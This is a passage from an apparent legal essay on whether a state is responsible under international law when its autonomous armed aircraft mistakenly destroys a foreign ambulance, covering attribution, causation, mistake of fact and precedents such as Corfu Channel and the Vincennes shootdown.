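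A state is responsible for what its soldiers do on duty, even when it forbade the act, and even though soldiers can refuse orders, make their own plans and go home at the end of a shift. An aircraft has no private capacity in which to act. If disobedience does not free a state from responsibility for a soldier, it is hard to see why a deviation should free it from responsibility for equipment that it chose, programmed and armed.

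One objection is that when a soldier exceeds their authority, the conduct is still human. Article 7 determines whether a human act counts as the state's despite the actor's disobedience, so it assumes that someone acted. A navigation fault is not disobedience, and calling it that likens the aircraft to a soldier without identifying the human act that the ILC Articles require.

This objection is correct, but it only rules out using the analogy to prove that there was an act. State B cannot rely on Article 7 for that and must identify the act as the attack, the launch or a failure to intervene. State A can then argue only that the act took a form its instructions did not allow, and the commentary rejects that argument. The reasons for rejecting it apply whether the instruction was given to a lieutenant or written into a configuration file.

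A second difficulty is that a machine's lack of a private capacity does not show that everything it does is official. A rifle has no private capacity either, yet it does not act for the state once a thief has stolen it from an army. The lack of a private capacity means only that State A cannot use the exception for private acts unless it can point to a person who was acting privately, such as an outsider who seizes control of the aircraft. A corrupted soldier, unlike the aircraft, remains an organ of the state. According to the commentary, if an official takes a bribe from another state, Article 7 would govern the responsibility of the official's own state towards a third country. An aircraft under a stranger's control has no official status that could keep its conduct attributable to State A, so State B would have to complain about poor security instead.

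Some of the reasons for Article 7 also apply to machines better than others. Spain and Bedjaoui were concerned about proof, and a weapon may record its instructions and its departure from them more exactly than any witness could. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs could help investigators, but warn that the opacity of AI may make it harder to gather and assess information about an incident. A perfect log would weaken the argument that nobody can discover what the orders were, although State A would normally hold that log. It would not affect Reuter's argument, because a state that could escape responsibility by proving a contrary instruction would still have strong reason to issue one.

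Kearney's point about the means of harm applies easily to autonomous systems, because an armed aircraft is itself the means. So does the European Court of Human Rights' holding in *Ilaşcu* (2004) that authorities are strictly liable under the European Convention on Human Rights for the conduct of their subordinates. Authorities must impose their will and "cannot shelter behind their inability to ensure that it is ...". The court was speaking of people, who sometimes defy even a careful government, but an army usually has more control over a machine, since it can test the software, limit the fuel or decline to use the system at all. An army that cannot keep its aircraft within a boundary therefore has a weak case for citing that boundary to avoid responsibility.

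One could also compare the machine to a dangerous animal. Many national legal systems make an animal's keeper liable, without proof of fault, for the damage it does. Pacholska raises the possibility that state responsibility for objects could follow this model as a general principle of law, but leaves it for further research. With this comparison, there is no need to treat the aircraft as if it had disobeyed someone. However, it would introduce a kind of liability for things that general international law does not now have, whereas the soldier analogy requires only that State A not be allowed to use its own instructions as a defence.

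### Outside the area and past the time limit

Suppose State A's officers confined the aircraft to an area ten kilometres inside their own border and limited its flight to four hours, but in the third hour it left the area and destroyed the ambulance in State B. If a soldier ordered to patrol the same area had crossed the border and fired on the ambulance, State A would have no defence on attribution. *Youmans* mentions a simpler example, in which a German sentry shot and killed someone in France from the German side of the frontier.

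State A therefore cannot treat the edge of the aircraft's search area as the limit of its responsibility. The officers drew that line for their own purposes, and State B never agreed to it. Whether State B can complain of the strike itself or only of some earlier decision still depends on whether one describes the attack as broadly as Gaeta does.

State A might also use the time limit to argue that its attack ended after four hours, so a strike in the fifth hour was not part of any attack it had launched. But the army's involvement can continue after permission to fly expires. A soldier who keeps fighting after being ordered to stop still acts for the state, and an armed aircraft still belongs to the state after its time limit passes. If the crew could have brought it down in the fifth hour, State B can also rely on their failure to do so.

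The reason for the deviation can change which rule applies. If an officer secretly extended the limit from four hours to eight, Article 7 applies directly, even if headquarters had forbidden the extension. If a defective clock kept the aircraft searching, attribution has to rest on the launch or another human act, and the analogy only helps rebut the objection that the software had instructions to stop. Suppose instead that a technician used military credentials to send the aircraft after a personal enemy across the border. The motive would be private, as the constable's was in *Mallén*, but the credentials might matter in the same way as his badge. State A could cite *Yeager*, but launching an armed aircraft through a military command system looks much more like an exercise of state power than asking for money at an airline counter does.

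State B's case would be easier to make if similar incidents had happened before. The commentary notes that it may not be necessary to distinguish official from private conduct when the conduct is systematic or recurrent, because the state then knew or ought to have known of it and should have prevented it. The same reasoning applies to a machine. If this model of aircraft had flown outside its area on three earlier flights and the army kept using it unchanged, State B could rely on the decision to keep flying it, without comparing the aircraft to a soldier.

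State A's instructions may still help it when the question is whether it breached its obligation. The commentary separates that question from attribution, and accepts that ignored instructions may be relevant to it. If the officers chose the area carefully and tested the time limit, that could be evidence that they took precautions. Their order would be much weaker evidence if nobody had checked that the aircraft could follow it.

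## Can the machine's choice count as a separate cause of the harm?

State A can concede that its army launched the aircraft and that its own orders are no excuse, and still deny that the launch caused the loss. The software selected the ambulance, the place and the time. State A may argue that this selection was a new cause that broke the causal link between the launch and the loss.

### A later choice that takes over

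Many national legal systems accept arguments of this kind. Suppose a farmer carelessly leaves a shotgun in an unlocked shed, and a neighbour takes it and deliberately kills a rival. The farmer's carelessness made the killing possible, but most people would say that the neighbour caused the death. Lawyers call the neighbour's act an intervening act. In *Causation in the Law*, which the International Law Commission cites in its commentary, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explain that a later act usually relieves the first person of responsibility if it is free, deliberate and informed. A freak coincidence can have the same effect. If a falling tree kills a slightly injured person on the way to hospital, whoever injured them did not legally cause the death.

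The ILC Articles have no general rule on intervening acts, but the commission gave weight to the separate choices of other states. A state that gives another state material aid "does not normally assume the risk" that the recipient will use it unlawfully. Under Article 16, the assisting state is responsible for its assistance only if it knew the circumstances of the wrongful act and meant to help.

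State A would like to be treated as such a supplier, one that provided the aircraft and left the rest to the software. But a state that receives aid has its own obligations, and the victim can bring a claim against it, which is impossible against an aircraft. When the neighbour's act relieves the farmer of responsibility, the neighbour becomes responsible instead, but if the software's selection relieved State A, nobody would be responsible.

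An awkward result does not prove a causal link, so the selection itself also needs examining. The neighbour's act counts as a separate cause because the neighbour knew what the gun would do, had reasons for using it and could have left it in the shed. The aircraft's software compared sensor readings with a profile that officers had loaded. It had no purpose apart from theirs, and they launched the aircraft so that the software would settle the time and place. Its selection was the next step in their plan, so it would be odd to treat it as a separate cause.

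A mistaken match is at most an accident, not a free and informed decision to do something else. If State A objected that the plan was to hit army trucks, it would therefore have to argue coincidence and show that the accident was extraordinary.

Even if future software has aims and an understanding of its own, this alone would not relieve State A of responsibility. The soldiers who killed Youmans and Caire had both, yet Mexico was still responsible because the law treated their free choices as its own. State A's argument would work only if the law recognised the machine as an actor separate from the army that fielded it, which no rule of international law now does.

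### Causing a breach and causing a loss

State B must show causation to obtain compensation for the ambulance. If the rule it relies on forbids a particular result, it must also show causation to establish the breach. An intervening act would affect breach and compensation differently.

Under rules about conduct, an intervening act may make no difference to the breach. The commission notes that sometimes the breach lies in failing to take precautions, even if no harm follows. If State A's officers skipped such a precaution, they were in breach when they activated the aircraft, regardless of what the software selected an hour later, and would have been even if it had found nothing.

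The Bosnia Genocide case of 2007 shows that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent a harm even when the harm itself is not attributed to it. Bosnian Serb forces had massacred the men of Srebrenica in July 1995. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because the authorities in Belgrade had strong influence over the killers, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk and did nothing. Bosnia did not have to prove that Belgrade definitely had the power to stop the massacres, only that it had the means to try and manifestly refrained from using them.

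To decide on compensation, the court asked whether the genocide would have happened even if Serbia had done everything it could. It could not conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have prevented the genocide, so it awarded no money. Bosnia had not explicitly asked for any, according to an article summary in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*. The court did declare that Serbia had broken its obligation.

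State B could end up in the same position if it relies on a missing precaution. Suppose the officers never tested the target profile on images of civilian vehicles. State B would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the army would then have changed the profile or grounded the aircraft. If it cannot show both, it may get only a declaration.

State B can avoid much of this difficulty if it can show that the attack itself was unlawful, since the attack plainly destroyed the ambulance. The software's selection would then be part of the wrongful act and could not come between that act and the loss. Gaeta's broad description of an attack has this practical advantage because it includes whatever the weapon hits.

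### How remote a loss can be

Article 31 of the ILC Articles requires a responsible state to make full reparation for the injury that its wrongful act caused. The standard comes from a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state should, as far as it can, "wipe out all the consequences" of its wrong.

The International Law Commission's commentary limits reparation to injury that results from the wrongful act and is ascribable to it, so the Commission did not take "all the consequences" literally. The act must have been a cause in fact, which usually means that the loss would not have happened without it. The loss must not be too remote. The Commission gave no single formula for remoteness, but noted that tribunals have looked at whether the loss was direct, foreseeable or proximate. It may also matter whether officials caused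 the harm deliberately, and whether the broken rule exists to prevent that kind of harm. The required link can differ from one obligation to another.

The commission cites the Naulilaa award of 1928 to illustrate foreseeability. German troops had attacked Portuguese posts in Angola in 1914, while Portugal was neutral, and Portugal's claim included losses from a later uprising among the local population. The arbitrators held that a wrongdoer does not escape responsibility merely because other events came between its act and damage that it foresaw or even wanted. But they excluded damage connected to the act only by an unforeseen chain of exceptional circumstances, with causes outside the wrongdoer's control. State A could cite that exclusion, but it would have to argue that the strike was exceptional and unforeseen, which is difficult because the weapon was built to destroy vehicles and the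 strike destroyed one.

In *Armed Activities* (2022), the International Court of Justice decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the wrongful acts the Court had identified in 2005. The Congo claimed for all damage that would not have occurred without those acts, whatever else had intervened. It included atrocities by rebel groups, arguing that the groups could not have committed them without Ugandan support. Uganda replied that this "but for" causation was not enough.

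The court required the "sufficiently direct and certain" link that it had used in the Bosnia case, and held that the claimant must normally prove it. It awarded nothing for damage by rebel groups outside Uganda's control in areas where Uganda had breached no duty of vigilance. Where Uganda had unlawfully supported a group, the court would examine each kind of damage to see whether the support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause. In the district of Ituri, however, Uganda was the occupying power and had failed in its duties, so it owed reparation for all damage from the conflict there, even damage by third parties, unless it could show that its failure had not caused a particular injury.

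The rebels were people with aims of their own, so their acts were much better candidates for intervening acts than anything a present-day weapon does. Even so, those acts did not automatically relieve Uganda of responsibility, which depended largely on what it controlled and what it had a duty to prevent. State A had more control over its aircraft than Uganda had over the militias in Ituri, but State B could not simply rely on the reversed burden of proof, because the court justified that reversal by the occupation.

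The damage to the ambulance and the injuries to the people in it would easily pass the test. The death of a patient across town who was waiting for the ambulance would be a less clear case. A claim by State B that the strike had damaged its whole economy would probably fail for lack of proof. The court dismissed a similar claim by the Congo because, according to the case note *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda*, the Congo had not sufficiently demonstrated a direct causal nexus. Each answer would be the same if an officer had picked the target.

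### Two causes at once

A court might accept that the software's selection was a separate cause of the harm without accepting that it replaced the launch as a cause. The commission found that tribunals generally do not reduce reparation when something else contributed to the harm, unless the injured party was itself at fault. In the Tehran hostages case, the ICJ held Iran fully responsible for the detention from the moment its authorities failed to protect the embassy, even though militant students had seized it.

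The commission adds that the case for full reparation is even stronger if the other cause is a private individual or a natural event such as a flood, because there might then be no other state that is separately responsible. A component of State A's own weapon is hardly a better reason than a flood to reduce the reparation State A owes.

There is an exception for harm that a tribunal can divide between causes. In the *Zafiro* case, Britain claimed for damage done partly by the Chinese crew of an American ship and partly by Filipino insurgents and perhaps others. Nobody could tell how much of it the crew had done. The tribunal held the United States liable for all the damage, but refused interest because the crew had not caused a considerable part of it. In 2022 the International Court of Justice likewise held that concurrent causes do not by themselves exempt a state from reparation, though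 the court may sometimes divide the reparation between several wrongdoers.

### Mines and the missing human choice

Nobody chooses when a mine explodes or whom it hits. If harm could be traced to a state only when a human made a decision at the last moment, cases about mines should have failed for that reason.

*The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), decided by the International Court of Justice, concerned four British warships that sailed through the strait between Corfu and Albania on 22 October 1946. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944, found no mines and checked it again the following year. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Albanian coast, and a second destroyer, *Volage*, hit another while towing it. By Britain's count, 44 people died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut loose 22 moored mines in the same place.

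Britain first suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but offered almost no evidence. It mainly argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. The court found the proof insufficient for such a serious charge and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

Britain succeeded with a narrower argument, that nobody could have mined the channel without Albania's knowledge. The court refused to presume knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian waters, but it inferred knowledge from other evidence. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours. The experts also ran a test on a moonless night, in which observers at a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout clearly saw and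 heard a motor ship sailing without lights.

Albania therefore had to notify shipping and warn the approaching squadron. Even if the minelayers had come only the night before, the coastal authorities had almost two hours between sighting the squadron and the first explosion, and they did nothing. The court held Albania responsible for the explosions, the damage and the deaths, although it had found only a failure to warn. According to the commission, Britain recovered its full claim.

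*Corfu Channel* shows that a state can owe reparation for a particular explosion even if nobody chose its moment or victim. However, Albania disputed what it had known, and its counsel accepted that it would have been responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships, so the judges did not have to decide whether the mine's own operation had broken the chain. The case also does not make a state liable for every dangerous device on its territory, because Albania knew of the mines and could see which ships were heading for them. The case is a close parallel for State B if a supervisor watched the aircraft approach the ambulance and failed to recall it, and a looser one if nobody in State A knew that the ambulance was there.

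The ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* comes closer to State A's position, because the respondent state had the mines laid. Early in 1984, people paid or instructed by a US government agency laid mines in or near Nicaraguan ports. The ICJ held the United States responsible for the minelaying and for failing to warn shipping, even though no American had decided which ship would touch a mine. But people had picked each harbour, so less was left to the mines than to a roaming aircraft. The court never decided how much of the resulting loss the United States had to repair, because Nicaragua dropped the case before the court set any compensation.

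The American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine in the Persian Gulf in April 1988. Four days later, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms, claiming self-defence. As evidence that Iran had laid the mine, it pointed to other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ considered this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive. The American argument failed for lack of proof that Iran had laid the mine, so the case does not show that a mine's automatic operation breaks causation.

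One passage in *Oil Platforms* is more helpful to State A. The ICJ remarked of an earlier incident that nobody had shown that Iran meant the mine specifically for American vessels. But the court was considering whether the United States had suffered an armed attack that justified force in self-defence. An unaimed device might therefore fail to satisfy a particular primary rule even if the person who laid it caused the explosion.

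The 1907 Hague convention on automatic contact mines prohibits laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The states that agreed to this expected drifting mines to be dangerous once no one could control them, and they required the side that released them to limit the danger. State A's maximum flight time has a similar purpose.

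The rule does not, however, determine who pays for a ship that is damaged or sunk, or make every explosion within the hour lawful. It also applies only in wartime, which is why the International Court of Justice based Albania's duty to warn on broader principles, including elementary considerations of humanity. The one-hour limit cannot apply directly to aircraft, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a weapon's user has no further connection with it once control ends.

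### What State A had to foresee

State A can reasonably say that a minelayer knows roughly what will happen, but its own officers did not. A contact mine stays where someone anchored it and explodes when something touches it, while the aircraft searches a whole district and attacks anything that resembles its target profile. If the aircraft's software learned from examples, it may also misidentify objects for reasons no engineer could have listed beforehand.

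In a 2026 blog post about cyber operations, Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, separates factual causation from legal causation, which also depends on whether the connection is sufficiently direct and foreseeable. A state that uses AI knowingly releases it into an environment where it may interact in unintended ways, as with malicious code that spreads beyond its target. If the state has not adequately tested, safeguarded or supervised the system, Marques would treat harm from the system's predictable behaviour as a foreseeable effect of using it.

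That covers careless deployment well, but State A will plead that it tested the aircraft thoroughly and the error was still a surprise. Whether such an error is foreseeable depends mostly on how specifically one describes it. Nobody could have foreseen that this aircraft would hit this ambulance on this road at twenty past two. If the law required that much detail, hardly anyone would be liable for damage done by a mine, because no minelayer can foresee which ship will arrive or when. At the other extreme, State B could say that State A should have foreseen that something might go wrong. That is true of almost any activity, so this test would exclude no harm as too remote.

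The commission's reference to the purpose of the broken rule suggests a level in between. The rules on distinguishing targets exist because weapons may hit the wrong people and objects. If a weapon designed to attack military vehicles hits a civilian one, the harm is therefore the kind its users had to guard against, even if the cause was an odd shadow or a roof rack that no test included. State A would have a better remoteness argument if the aircraft's radio link had switched off incubators in a hospital below. That harm would be quite unlike the harm the targeting rules address, whether or not the flight was wrongful.

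Unpredictability may even count against State A. If its officers knew that nobody could predict what the software would mistake for a truck, they could foresee that it would sometimes make such a mistake. This reasoning comes close to making a state responsible for every accident with a learning system, so it needs a limit. State B would still have to show a breach, and the harm would have to be of the relevant kind.

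That second condition is fairly easy to meet for an armed aircraft. The software can go wrong in countless ways, but most of the errors that matter end with a warhead exploding in the wrong place, so the kind of harm is foreseeable even though the possible errors vary widely. The harm would be less foreseeable with a system that could take many kinds of action.

### An enemy at the controls

Suppose instead that an enemy hacker seizes control of the aircraft, sees the ambulance through its camera and steers into it. This is much more like the neighbour with the shotgun, because someone outside State A's forces has made a free, deliberate and informed choice. The hacker may also be working for another state that can be held responsible. If State B claims that State A attacked the ambulance, State A can reply that the hacker did.

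Other kinds of interference leave more of the original operation in place. An enemy who jams navigation signals may want only to keep the aircraft away from a base. If the aircraft then drifts across the border and attacks the ambulance, the jammer did not choose that target, and the aircraft is still carrying out the search that State A ordered. Corrupting the software's training data is an intermediate case, because the enemy may intend mistakes without choosing a particular victim.

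Marques would make foreseeability decisive here too. Because security specialists already know many ways to manipulate machine learning, a state that fails to prepare for them cannot easily call an attack unforeseeable. On this view, only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain. Hart and Honoré's approach gives more weight to the hacker's deliberate choice, even when the hacked state could have expected such an attack.

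The two approaches are easier to reconcile once State B specifies which obligation it relies on. In the Tehran case, the students' deliberate acts did not relieve Iran of responsibility for failing to protect the embassy, because Iran had a duty to protect it against such acts. If State A had a duty to secure its armed aircraft and left a known flaw open, it cannot treat a hacker's use of that flaw as an unrelated event. Under the commission's approach to concurrent causes, State A might owe reparation for the whole loss.

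State B would still have to prove that better security would have kept the hacker out. If the hacker would have defeated any reasonable defence, State B may be unable to establish a breach, or may get only a declaration, as Bosnia did. It would then do better to claim against the state behind the hacker, if it can identify that state.

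## Is a machine's mistake a breach, and can the state be excused?

State A can accept that its army attacked the ambulance and caused the loss, and still deny that it broke the law. Its officers believed, on good grounds, that the aircraft would attack only military vehicles. Lawyers call a false belief about the situation a mistake of fact. Whether the mistake helps State A depends on the rule State B relies on, because some rules forbid causing a result and others forbid only failing to take care to avoid it.

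### How much care a rule demands

A state can breach a strict obligation no matter how hard it tried to comply. For example, a military aircraft may not enter another state's airspace without permission. If one strays over the border because of a faulty compass, its state is in breach unless that state has a recognised excuse. The pilot's honest belief that the aircraft was still in its own state's airspace doesn't change this, even if any pilot would have believed the same.

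Under a reasonableness standard, a tribunal asks whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision with the information available at the time. A sincere belief is not enough, so State A would lose if the officers had time for a check that would have corrected it.

Due diligence usually concerns harm that others cause, but in 2023 Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders applied it to an army's own targeting decisions. They consider it the minimum standard for a machine that takes over such decisions from a person, according to Deeks, a law professor who has written about AI errors in the resort to force. Due diligence overlaps heavily with reasonableness, but it directs attention to the whole process of buying, testing and monitoring a weapon. This focus suits autonomous weapons because people make most of the relevant decisions before launch.

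Few treaties specify which standard applies, so lawyers have to work it out separately for the conduct of war and for the decision to use force at all.

### Honest mistakes in targeting

Some rules of IHL set their own standard of care. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, so an army that checks as well as it can does not breach this duty if the check fails. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether a mistaken attack on civilians violates the principle of distinction.

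The case for a strict reading, as Pacholska reports it, is that the treaty's drafters wrote wilfulness into the definition of the war crime of attacking civilians but left it out of the basic prohibition. This suggests that a state can breach the prohibition without acting wilfully.

A little case law supports the other side. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission was one of the very few bodies that could decide a state's responsibility for IHL violations. In 2005 it accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the High Court in London, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described the principle as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians, though it may not have needed to say so to decide the case. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken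 similar positions. Pacholska calls this support modest but finds no clear practice against it.

States often pay the families of people they killed by mistake without admitting liability. Some scholars infer from this that states do not regard reasonable mistakes as violations. Pacholska rejects the inference because states also make such payments after obvious violations.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, proposed a middle position in a series of blog posts in January 2020, which Hathaway and Khan summarise in *“Mistakes” in War* (2024). If a mistake is honest but unreasonable, the attacker has necessarily failed to take some feasible precaution and has breached IHL. If it is both honest and reasonable, no rule addresses it directly, but Milanovic reads the rules as a whole to mean that the attacker has not committed a violation.

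Two bombings during NATO's 1999 campaign in Yugoslavia illustrate the issue. In one, a pilot aimed at a railway bridge, a lawful target, without knowing that a train was about to cross it. The bomb hit the train. The bridge was still standing, and the pilot fired a second bomb at it, which also hit the train. Ten people died. Investigators for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, but recommended no further investigation.

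In the other, an American crew using an outdated map destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office. Milanovic considers the mistake honest but probably unreasonable, because there were plenty of feasible ways to avoid it.

The embassy case resembles an attack by an autonomous weapon more closely than the bridge case does. The crew carried out the mission as planned, and the error lay in data that other people had prepared. A target profile that matches ambulances as well as trucks is the same kind of error. Under Milanovic's approach, State B would look for a feasible step that State A's army left out, such as a test on civilian vehicles or a tighter limit on area and time. Under the strict reading, State B would only need to show that the weapon hit an ambulance. Some scholars, including Crootof (2016) in *War Torts*, would go further and make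 states strictly liable for serious violations by such weapons, but states have not agreed to this.

### Using force by mistake

If State A and State B were at peace, State B would also invoke Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which bans the use of force between states. State A could then plead mistake, saying either that it never meant to use force against State B or that it meant to but wrongly believed it was under attack.

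The first plea succeeds if the ban covers only intentional force, as most commentators think. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, distinguishes two versions of this view. Many commentators require hostile intent towards the particular state. Under that version, State A did not breach the ban if it sent its aircraft to destroy rebel trucks on its own side of the border, because it had no hostile intent towards State B. A looser version requires only an intent to use force somewhere, which State A plainly had when it launched an armed aircraft. A missile that goes off through a technical fault would not breach the ban under either version.

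Buchan argues that neither intention nor negligence is necessary. After the embassy bombing, China told the Security Council that the act was a blatant breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". More recently, Australia and New Zealand have said that the relevant effects of a cyber operation are those that were "intended or reasonably expected". Buchan also argues on practical grounds that a victim should not lose the protection of the Charter because the attacking state's software malfunctioned.

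The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. China did not cite Article 2(4), and Buchan concedes that its complaint could also have been about negligence. In a border dispute with Cameroon, Nigeria argued that any intrusion by its troops resulted from an "honest belief" or a "reasonable mistake". The ICJ did not decide in 2002 whether this excused Nigeria, because its ruling on who owned the territory had already given Cameroon a sufficient remedy.

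Buchan limits the strict rule by requiring that a reasonable state would have foreseen the forcible effects. If a surveillance drone crashes in a storm that forecasters had predicted, the state that sent it is responsible for the damage, but not if the storm could not reasonably have been foreseen. Unlike a negligence test, this rule does not excuse a state that took care to prevent foreseeable harm. Buchan gives the example of a state that plants malicious software in a nuclear facility's closed network and takes reasonable steps to keep it there. If a technician accidentally lets it out, the state is still responsible for the damage in other countries.

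Buchan is less strict about hacking, however, and would clear a state that was reasonably confident in its training and security. That looks a lot like a standard of care. The two approaches may give the same answer when a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody expected, but they differ when an army knows about a danger, reduces it as far as it can and launches anyway.

The second plea concerns Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a literal reading, a state that responds to an attack that never happened has no such right, however convincing the false alarm was. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ called the requirement of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective", which supports this reading, but the court was rejecting an American claim to discretion and did not decide what follows from an honest mistake.

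Some state practice favours excusing mistakes. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it mistakenly believed it was under attack, and, as Deeks notes, governments including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil seemed to agree. The RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) calls state practice inconsistent and describes a customary defence of mistake as "emerging" at best. Milanovic would accept a narrow defence for honest and reasonable mistakes made when reacting on the spot, with no time to deliberate.

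Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, including when it leaves self-defence to a machine. The state would need enough good training data, tests during development and again in realistic conditions, and a legal review of the weapon. Deeks also wants very high confidence in the system's performance, friendly hackers who try to break into it, and trials against an opposing system. Reasonableness might already require all this. If it doesn't, Deeks argues that states should adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that does, much as they sometimes regulate a hazard before the science is certain.

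### Three accidents at sea

Deeks tries out these standards on three invented accidents involving armed underwater vehicles that a state deploys for its defence.

In the first, the vehicles stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles if they detect an attack or an imminent threat. They have passed the navy's standard tests. Two foreign warships pass peacefully through the state's territorial waters, as the law of the sea allows, and the vehicles misread this as the start of an attack and sink both ships. The training data may have been poor, or the designers may have made the system too sensitive. It may also be impossible to find out what went wrong.

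On a strict reading of the Charter, the state that deployed the vehicles has clearly committed a wrongful act. Under the objective reasonableness standard, it might not have, but Deeks would make it prove that the error was equivalent to an honest and reasonable mistake. It would also have to switch the vehicles off and retest them. Under the stricter standard, it would probably lose, because thorough testing and a demand for very high confidence should have exposed the fault. IHL adds little, since warships are military objectives. The main question there is whether the state had reviewed the weapon properly.

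In the second accident, a rival state sabotages the vehicles by corrupting their training data, knowing that this may make them fire at harmless objects. The vehicles misidentify a neighbouring country's 1,000-passenger cruise ship as a naval vessel about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on the neighbour's territory.

If the rival corrupted the data before the legal review, the deploying state is probably responsible, provided that a reasonable state would have protected the data and run tests that revealed the damage. If the rival got past reasonable security after testing, the deploying state can argue that it met the standard. Deeks would also ask whether the vehicles could disable themselves after a hack. Under the stricter standard, the state would probably be responsible unless its cybersecurity was very strong and a reasonable state would not have expected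 anyone to have the skill to defeat it.

The rival may also be responsible. Few lawyers would call corrupting data a use of force in itself, but if the rival could foresee missile launches, there is a good argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against the neighbour. It arguably also breached IHL by taking no steps to ensure that the sabotaged vehicles would spare civilians.

In the third accident, two states' uncrewed vehicles meet just outside one state's territorial waters. The coastal state's vehicles approach and use active sonar to study the others, which respond by jamming it. The coastal state's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. The other state's vehicles are programmed to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink the coastal state's vehicles. Each system did roughly what its designers intended, but neither state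 had considered that its system might meet another uncrewed one.

Deeks finds neither design inherently unlawful. The United States, for example, does not regard warning shots as a use of force. But the coastal state may have been unreasonable to treat jamming, which is not very threatening, as a reason to shoot. It is harder to judge whether the other state's response was lawful self-defence, especially with no lives at stake. Deeks prefers to conclude that both states acted unreasonably, because such encounters are now easy to foresee. The stricter standard makes that conclusion even easier to reach, since it would have required trials against other systems and a higher threshold for firing. Neither state breached IHL, because the missiles hit only military equipment.

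Deeks thinks the extra checks would very likely have prevented all three accidents. This is plausible for the third, where a trial against another system would have revealed the spiral, but less certain for the first. If even the developers cannot explain the error, a tribunal has no obvious way to tell whether one more test would have caught it, and the result may depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

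### Whose belief counts?

The defence of honest and reasonable mistake requires that somebody believed something. Nobody in State A believed that the ambulance was an army truck, because nobody there knew it existed. The software only registered an incorrect match, which is not a belief and so cannot be an honest one.

A tribunal could ask whether a careful soldier with the same sensor data would have made the same error. This test works fairly well when the soldier would have seen the scene as the machine did. But suppose the aircraft carried only radar, on which the ambulance and a truck look alike. A soldier watching the radar would have confused them too, but a careful one might not have fired without looking at the vehicle. The tribunal would then end up examining the conduct of the people who decided that radar was enough.

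As with proportionality, it is more workable to examine what the officers believed when they activated the aircraft, as Pacholska also does. If faulty information leads to a mistaken attack, the legal question is whether the commander complied with the duty to verify the target, regardless of whether the information came from software or human sentries. The officers cannot verify each target when the aircraft finds its own, so their belief has to be about how reliably it will tell targets apart in this area on this day.

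A belief of that kind can be correct and still lead to a destroyed ambulance. Suppose the officers knew from tests that the software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in every thousand. If the aircraft examines 500 civilian vehicles before it meets a real target, and the errors are independent of each other, it has about a 39 per cent chance of attacking one of them first. The officers accepted that risk with correct information, and State A would have to defend their choice. Its defence would be much stronger if the aircraft was likely to encounter only five civilian vehicles.

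The usual reason for leniency about mistakes, that there was little time to decide, is also weaker here. Milanovic's narrow defence is for people who must react at once, and the law makes allowances for a sailor who has seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. Software may also have only seconds, but the people who set its firing threshold had months, so their decision deserves the closer scrutiny that the law gives to planning.

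That approach may leave no single person whose belief matters. The engineers may have known about the error rate and not told the officers, who then relied in good faith on a reassuring summary. A state should not be excused because the officers didn't know about the problem and the engineers had no role in the attack. Both groups worked for State A, and under a due-diligence standard a tribunal could examine why the warning never reached the officers.

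### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking Iranian fighter jet. Buchan attributes the misidentification to the ship's air-defence system, but the US Navy's inquiry found that the system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing. Crew members under stress misread the data and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them.

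Iran sued at the ICJ in 1989. It claimed that the crew had fired deliberately, but added that even a mistaken identification would have amounted to "gross negligence and recklessness" and would have been no less unlawful. Buchan takes this as some support for a negligence standard, but it could also be an ordinary fallback argument by a claimant unsure of proving intent. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on the argument, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. According to Papp (2016), the court had still not decided the merits of any case about an attack on an aircraft.

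Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. All 176 people on board died. Iran first blamed a mechanical problem, but three days later it admitted that its military had fired two surface-to-air missiles, according to CTV News' *Iran challenges four countries in UN court over jet it downed*. It blamed human error and said that the aircraft had turned towards a sensitive military base. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the missile crew had moved their unit without realigning it properly, which gave them a false picture of the airliner's course. At the end of 2020 Iran's government set aside $150,000 for each victim's family.

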